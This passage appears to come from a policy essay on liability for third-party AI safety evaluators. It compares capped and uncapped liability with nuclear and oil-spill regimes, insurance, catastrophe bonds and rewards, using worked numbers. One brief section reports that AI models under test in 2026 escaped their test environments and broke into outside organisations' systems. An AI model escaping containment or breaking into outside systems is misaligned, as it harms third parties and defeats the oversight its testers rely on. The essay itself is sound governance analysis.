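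Under a low cap, however, the evaluator has the least reason to check developers that have already found the obvious problems. If a developer's own testing had cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the first dollar of outside testing would reduce the evaluator's expected liability by only 25 cents under a $5 million cap. The evaluator would then do no testing, while a fully liable one would spend $391,000, even though the remaining risk would still amount to $5 million in expected harm.

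The developer's liability also has gaps, because it may depend on proof of fault and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer can pay. The criminal who misused the system will rarely be able to compensate anyone. Spier and Van Loo treat wrongdoers' inability to pay as a reason to make platforms liable for harm others do through them. By the same reasoning, the developer should be liable before the evaluator, because the developer controls the system and earns most of the money from it. The evaluator's liability matters most when the developer cannot pay or does not expect to.

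### Harm caused by a test

An evaluator can also do harm during testing. It may give a model real hacking tools to test the model's abilities, and the model may get out of the test environment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations.

Whoever runs such a test causes the harm directly rather than failing to stop someone else. Coffee's reasons for a cap fit this case poorly. He wanted to limit what an auditor pays for a client's fraud, but a careful evaluator can do a great deal to contain its own experiments. Testing hacking skills on a computer connected to the internet also resembles using explosives more than auditing does, and strict liability is already the usual rule for explosives.

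Liability for a missed danger encourages the evaluator to test more, while liability for accidents discourages testing by making each test more expensive. If every $100,000 of testing carried a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million accident, a dollar of testing would cost $1.10 with expected accident losses included, and the evaluator with the $5 million cap would spend $82,000 instead of $92,000. That reduction is small, and the evaluator should count the cost of accidents when choosing tests. It could also lower that cost by isolating its computers better, which would protect outsiders without reducing testing.

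## Ways to set the cap other than by fees

A cap based on fees is low when an evaluation is cheap and zero when it is free. Lawmakers could instead base the cap on a fixed sum, on the developer's revenue or damages, or on a minimum fee that they set. Ideally, an evaluator's liability would rise with the harm, stay within what the evaluator can pay, leave the work worth taking and be hard to manipulate. Each alternative fails at least one of these tests.

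### One evaluation under six caps

Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 to test a system for a developer with $10 billion of annual revenue, and the system then does $1 billion of harm. As in the earlier example, an untested system has a 5 per cent chance of causing the harm, and each $69,000 of testing halves that chance. The table assumes that the evaluator always has to pay and has the assets or insurance to do so. The percentages and minimums are illustrations, except for the percentage in the last row, which comes from a proposal for software.

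| Basis of the cap | Evaluator owes | Testing it would choose | Lowest fee that covers its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the fee | $5 million | $92,000 | $192,000 |
| 1% of the developer's damages, at least $5 million | $10 million | $161,000 | $261,000 |
| Fixed minimum of $20 million | $20 million | $230,000 | $330,000 |
| Ten times a required fee of $5 million | $50 million | $322,000 | $422,000 |
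| 1% of the developer's revenue | $100 million | $391,000 | $491,000 |
| 15% of the developer's revenue | $1 billion | $621,000 | $721,000 |

An uninsured evaluator with $3 million of assets would spend only $41,000 in every row, so none of these caps does much good without an insurance requirement.

A fixed minimum cap applies even if the evaluator charges nothing, so the parties cannot avoid it by cutting the fee. They could still call the work a research collaboration and argue that the rule does not apply. An evaluator that relies on donations would need about $330,000 from donors for each evaluation, or it would have to refuse the work. The $20 million minimum is less harsh on evaluators of harmless systems than it looks, because an evaluator never owes more than the damages. The minimum does not rise with the size of the disaster.

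Liability can also be set as a percentage of the developer's damages, the basis Partnoy preferred for auditors, so that it rises with the harm. With a share of 1 per cent and a floor of $5 million, the evaluator owes $10 million for $1 billion of harm and $100 million for $10 billion. The floor gives the evaluator something to lose in smaller cases. But the liability has no upper limit, so a large enough catastrophe would ruin the evaluator unless lawmakers added a second cap.

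A required fee of $5 million would raise a cap of ten times the fee to $50 million. It would also make the value of the evaluator's access to the developer's models smaller relative to the cap. In the earlier example, with a $500,000 fee and access worth $2 million, the evaluator gains $2.5 million by keeping quiet and risks $5 million, so it stays honest only if the chance of having to pay is above 50 per cent. With the required fee, it gains $7 million and risks $50 million, so the threshold falls to 14 per cent.

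However, the required fee is easy to evade. It is more than ten times what the evaluator needs to cover its costs, so the evaluator could quietly return most of it through free consulting or a donation. METR would also have to accept money that it now refuses on principle. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by having developers pay into a public fund that chooses and pays the evaluators.

The developer's revenue is much harder for the evaluator to manipulate, but it is only loosely related to danger. The cap would be very low for a new company with a powerful model and few customers. The model's training cost might be a better measure. A cap set at 1 per cent of that cost would be $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. But developers could record some of the spending as general research, and the cost of training a model of a given ability tends to fall over time. Both would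 lower the cap without making the model any safer.

### The 15 per cent proposal for software

The 15 per cent figure comes from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to devise a strategy against cyberattacks. Its March 2020 report, as Paul, Weiss (2020) summarised it, recommended making the final assemblers of software, hardware and firmware liable for damage from certain security incidents. A draft bill followed in July in the Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020). According to the opening letter, the staff wrote the proposals, and the Commissioners had neither edited nor approved them.

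The draft would have let users sue for physical harm or for economic losses above $75,000. A company that released a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability would have met the standard of care, so the rule was not strict liability. Damages would have been capped at 15 per cent of the liable company's revenue in the preceding year, with legal costs added to that. The draft gives no reason for the 15 per cent figure.

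The Cyberspace Solarium Commission draft based its cap on the revenue of the company that had to pay. An evaluator with ten clients that each pay $500,000 has revenue of $5 million, so the same rule would cap its damages at $750,000. In the example, that is too little to make any testing worthwhile. Using the developer's revenue instead would raise the cap to $1.5 billion, far more than the evaluator could pay. The draft also exempted products that nobody tries to make money from, and a similar rule for evaluators would exempt those that work for free.

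Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, notes that the draft leaves unclear whether its cap applies to each victim or to all of them together. If 425 of the 500 largest American companies used the same software and each could recover up to the cap, the total could reach 6,375 per cent of the producer's annual revenue. A single cap for all victims would avoid this, but the first to win judgments might use up the money, so victims would have a reason to sue quickly.

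Under Coffee's cap, the first victim to win a judgment after an AI catastrophe could also take everything the evaluator owed. If 100 victims each lost $10 million and the cap was $5 million, the other 99 could get nothing. Musser suggests letting a defendant combine the lawsuits into one compulsory class action, in which a court divides a limited fund among everyone with a claim. He would set the fund as a percentage of the defendant's annual profits. This would work poorly for AI developers, because the fund would be zero for any developer that was losing money.

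### Nuclear plants

The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build reactors. Operators must accept all liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. This is close to strict liability with a cap, and claims are covered by several layers of funding.

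| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Charges after the accident | All 95 reactors in the scheme, equally | Up to about $158 million each, $15 billion in total |
| 5% surcharge | The same 95 reactors | About $7.9 million each, $750 million in total |

Together these come to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Operators have to pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so paying the full charge would take almost seven years. If the damage exceeds the total, Congress decides whether to provide more money, but the Act does not specify a source.

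No accident has yet needed the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

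Critics of the Act call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because operators do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both can be right, because the pool makes payment more certain up to the limit but operators have no financial reason to prevent harm above it.

The Act also contains a cap based on fees. Non-profit contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy can face civil penalties for breaking safety rules, but the penalties cannot exceed the management fees paid under the contract, so the cap is a multiple of one. The cap applies only to these penalties, since the government covers the contractors' liability to the public.

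### Oil tankers

Most seafaring countries, though not the United States, limit a tanker owner's liability for oil spills under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention. The owner is strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as acts of war, and must carry insurance if the ship transports more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo. The limit is 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40, for ships of up to 5,000 tons. It rises by 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker owes at most about 32.9 million SDR, or $46 million.

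An international fund raises the total available to 203 million SDR, and a supplementary fund raises it to 750 million in the countries that have joined that fund. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for both funds. The owner loses its limit if it caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result, but Coffee's cap has no such exception.

One advantage of basing a cap on tonnage is that officials measure it when they register the ship, and nobody can change it to suit a particular voyage. Tonnage is also roughly related to how much oil the ship can spill. But the limit does not depend on how much oil the ship actually spills or where, and a small spill on a crowded coast can cost more than a large one at sea.

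Shipping also has gatekeepers, called classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they are seaworthy. The convention directs most claims to the shipowner and protects many people who work for a ship from claims by victims. But in 2012 France's highest court upheld the liability of RINA, the society that had certified the tanker *Erika* before it broke up off Brittany in 1999, on the ground that RINA had been reckless.

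### What evaluators could borrow

The nuclear and oil schemes make the operator or owner, rather than the inspectors, pay first. Copying them closely would make the AI developer liable and leave the evaluator with little or no liability. The schemes' methods of calculating and sharing a limit could still be useful for evaluators.

American regulators require the smallest reactors to carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, using a formula based on the plant's capacity and the number of people living nearby. A cap for AI evaluators could similarly depend on the computing power used to train a system and the number of people who use it. These measures don't depend on the fee and have some connection with the harm the system could do. The formula would need careful definitions. The Price-Anderson Act counts a group of six 120-megawatt reactors as a single reactor, so the maximum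 charge for the group after an accident would be $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Developers might likewise argue that several models were versions of one.

A pool of evaluators would help victims more than it would improve testing. If 20 evaluators each agreed to pay up to $5 million after any member's failure, the victims could receive up to $100 million. But a careless evaluator would still pay only $5 million, so it would do no more testing than under a separate $5 million cap. The members would have some reason, though, to check one another's work and expel careless firms.

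Developers could build a much larger pool. Musser thinks it would be nearly impossible to divide charges after an accident among software companies, because they differ so much. But far fewer companies build the most advanced AI systems. If the six that signed the White House accord each paid the nuclear charge of $158 million, they would raise $948 million, nearly enough to cover the $1 billion of harm in the example. They would still disagree about how much each should pay, since they differ in size and in how dangerous their systems are.

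The Price-Anderson Act also reduces the advantage of suing first. Once payments exceed 15 per cent of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the rest. A similar rule would suit any evaluator whose liability is capped, however lawmakers set the cap.

Nuclear insurance also gives a rough idea of what cover for evaluators might cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an evaluator would pay $300,000 a year for $100 million of cover. It would also choose to spend $391,000 on testing under a $100 million cap, so its costs for one client would be $691,000, more than its $500,000 fee. Insurers would probably charge evaluators a higher rate, since they have decades of experience with reactors and almost none with evaluators.

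### Letting the insurer hire the evaluator

Ronen (2006) argues in *A proposed corporate governance reform* that heavier penalties do little as long as the client pays the auditor, because the client can raise the fee to compensate for the added risk. He proposes financial statement insurance instead. A company buys a policy that pays its investors if its accounts turn out to be false, and it publishes the amount of cover and the premium. The insurer, which will bear the loss, then chooses and pays the auditor.

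Ronen expects companies with honest accounts to get more cover at a lower price, so investors could tell from the published terms which companies to trust. *Financial Statements Insurance*, by Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath, presents a model in which this arrangement directs capital to the most efficient firms.

If this arrangement were applied to AI, the developer would buy insurance against harm to the public, and the insurer would hire the evaluator. In the example, an insurer that had promised $1 billion would want $621,000 of testing, which is also the best amount for society. The evaluator would lose its next contract with the insurer if it missed dangers, and would no longer lose work from the developer for reporting them. It would not need to bear a large liability itself.

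One of Ronen's incentives would be weaker in the AI case, because bystanders, unlike investors, cannot penalise a badly insured company. The law would therefore probably have to require developers to buy the cover. Even for company accounts, no insurer had offered such a policy voluntarily, according to *The Economist*, quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform*. *Choosing Gatekeepers* (Cunningham 2004) also treats it as uncertain whether insurers would stay solvent if the whole system of company reporting depended on them. If an insurer promised $1 billion of cover and could not pay it, the judgment-proof problem would only have moved to the insurer.

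### Selling the risk to investors

Cunningham's plan for auditors uses catastrophe bonds, which insurers have sold since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and floods. Investors put money into a separate company and receive interest. If the disaster happens, some or all of their money goes toward the claims. Cunningham would have audit firms issue such bonds to cover the rare audit failure large enough to destroy a firm. The firms or their insurers would still pay for ordinary failures.

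An evaluator with ten clients might issue $100 million of bonds. If investors demanded 3 per cent a year for the risk, on top of what a safe investment pays, the bonds would cost an extra $3 million a year, or $300,000 per client. That would add 60 per cent to a $500,000 fee, but the $100 million would already be available when victims claimed it.

Outsiders could infer from the price of the bonds what investors thought of an evaluator's work, and Cunningham suggests this could push auditors to do better. But investors would need to know something about that work, and an evaluator's tests may be hard to judge from outside. Bonds also need a trigger that anyone can check, such as a hurricane, and a court might take years to decide whether an AI system caused a disaster. Once the bonds are sold, investors bear the largest losses, so the evaluator has less reason to prevent them.

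Insurance and bonds both separate how much victims receive from how much the evaluator loses. *Bargaining for Salvation*, a law review note on auditors, lists "decoupled liability" among the options and argues that auditors should be free to bargain with a company's audit committee over which regime applies. With the two amounts separated, the cap could be set to make the evaluator careful, while somebody richer paid most of the victims' compensation.

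### Making the developer pay

The developer, which has $10 billion of revenue in the example, is the obvious candidate. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create federal product liability for AI. According to its findings, as reproduced on congress.wiki, product liability can address harms from AI by "incentivizing safety".

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with catastrophes too large for even the developer to pay for. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes charging developers for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award punitive damages, which are sums above the victim's loss, only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that condition when an AI system came close to doing far greater harm.

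Suppose each release of a system has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 million of ordinary harm and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages. The catastrophe adds $10 million of expected harm per release. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $1 billion to the $10 million award whenever the ordinary harm occurred.

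This would give the developer a strong reason to pay for honest testing, and the evaluator would not need $1 billion. But it might be hard to do under American law. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's loss will be constitutional, which would limit the award in the example to about $90 million. The catastrophe might also happen without a smaller accident first. And a developer could respond by fixing only the faults that cause ordinary harm, which is why Weil wants the largest awards in cases where the same precautions would reduce both ordinary harm and the risk of catastrophe.

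In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout draws on the nuclear precedent to argue that developers of the most advanced models, and nobody else, should be liable for catastrophic losses. Their liability would be strict but limited, with compulsory insurance. An evaluator that missed the danger would owe the victims nothing. This puts the liability on a party that can bear much more of it, and removes a reason for evaluators to refuse the most dangerous systems. But only reputation, or pressure from the developer's insurer, would then keep the evaluator honest when the developer wanted a quick approval.

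### Paying evaluators for what they find

All of these rules punish someone after a failure. In his article on rewards, Cunningham instead proposes paying gatekeepers extra when they find a problem they had no legal duty to look for. He quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who joked that if he paid one adviser $5 million when a merger went through, he should pay a second adviser $5 million only if it did not.

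In Cunningham's formula, a gatekeeper goes along with wrongdoing if the benefit exceeds the sum of the expected penalty, the loss of reputation and the reward for stopping it. The evaluator in the earlier example would gain $2.5 million by keeping quiet and faces a $5 million cap. If it has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay that amount, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. Leaving reputation aside, a reward of just over $1 million for reporting the danger would make reporting more profitable than keeping quiet.

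A reward can also encourage careful testing, even if the evaluator has no money to lose or charges no fee. If the evaluator with $3 million of assets also received $5 million for each real danger it found and reported, missing one would cost it $8 million, counting both its assets and the forgone reward. It would then spend $139,000 on testing instead of $41,000, and the chance of clearing a system that causes the harm would fall from 3.3 per cent to 1.25 per cent. Whoever funded the rewards would expect to pay about $188,000 per evaluation.

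Rewards could lead evaluators to exaggerate, so someone independent would have to confirm each danger before a reward is paid. The developer could not pay the rewards under the new Illinois and California laws, because an auditor's payment must not depend on the result. Lawmakers could keep that rule and let someone else pay the rewards. An insurer that hired the evaluator under Ronen's scheme would be a natural choice, because finding dangers before release could save it from paying claims.
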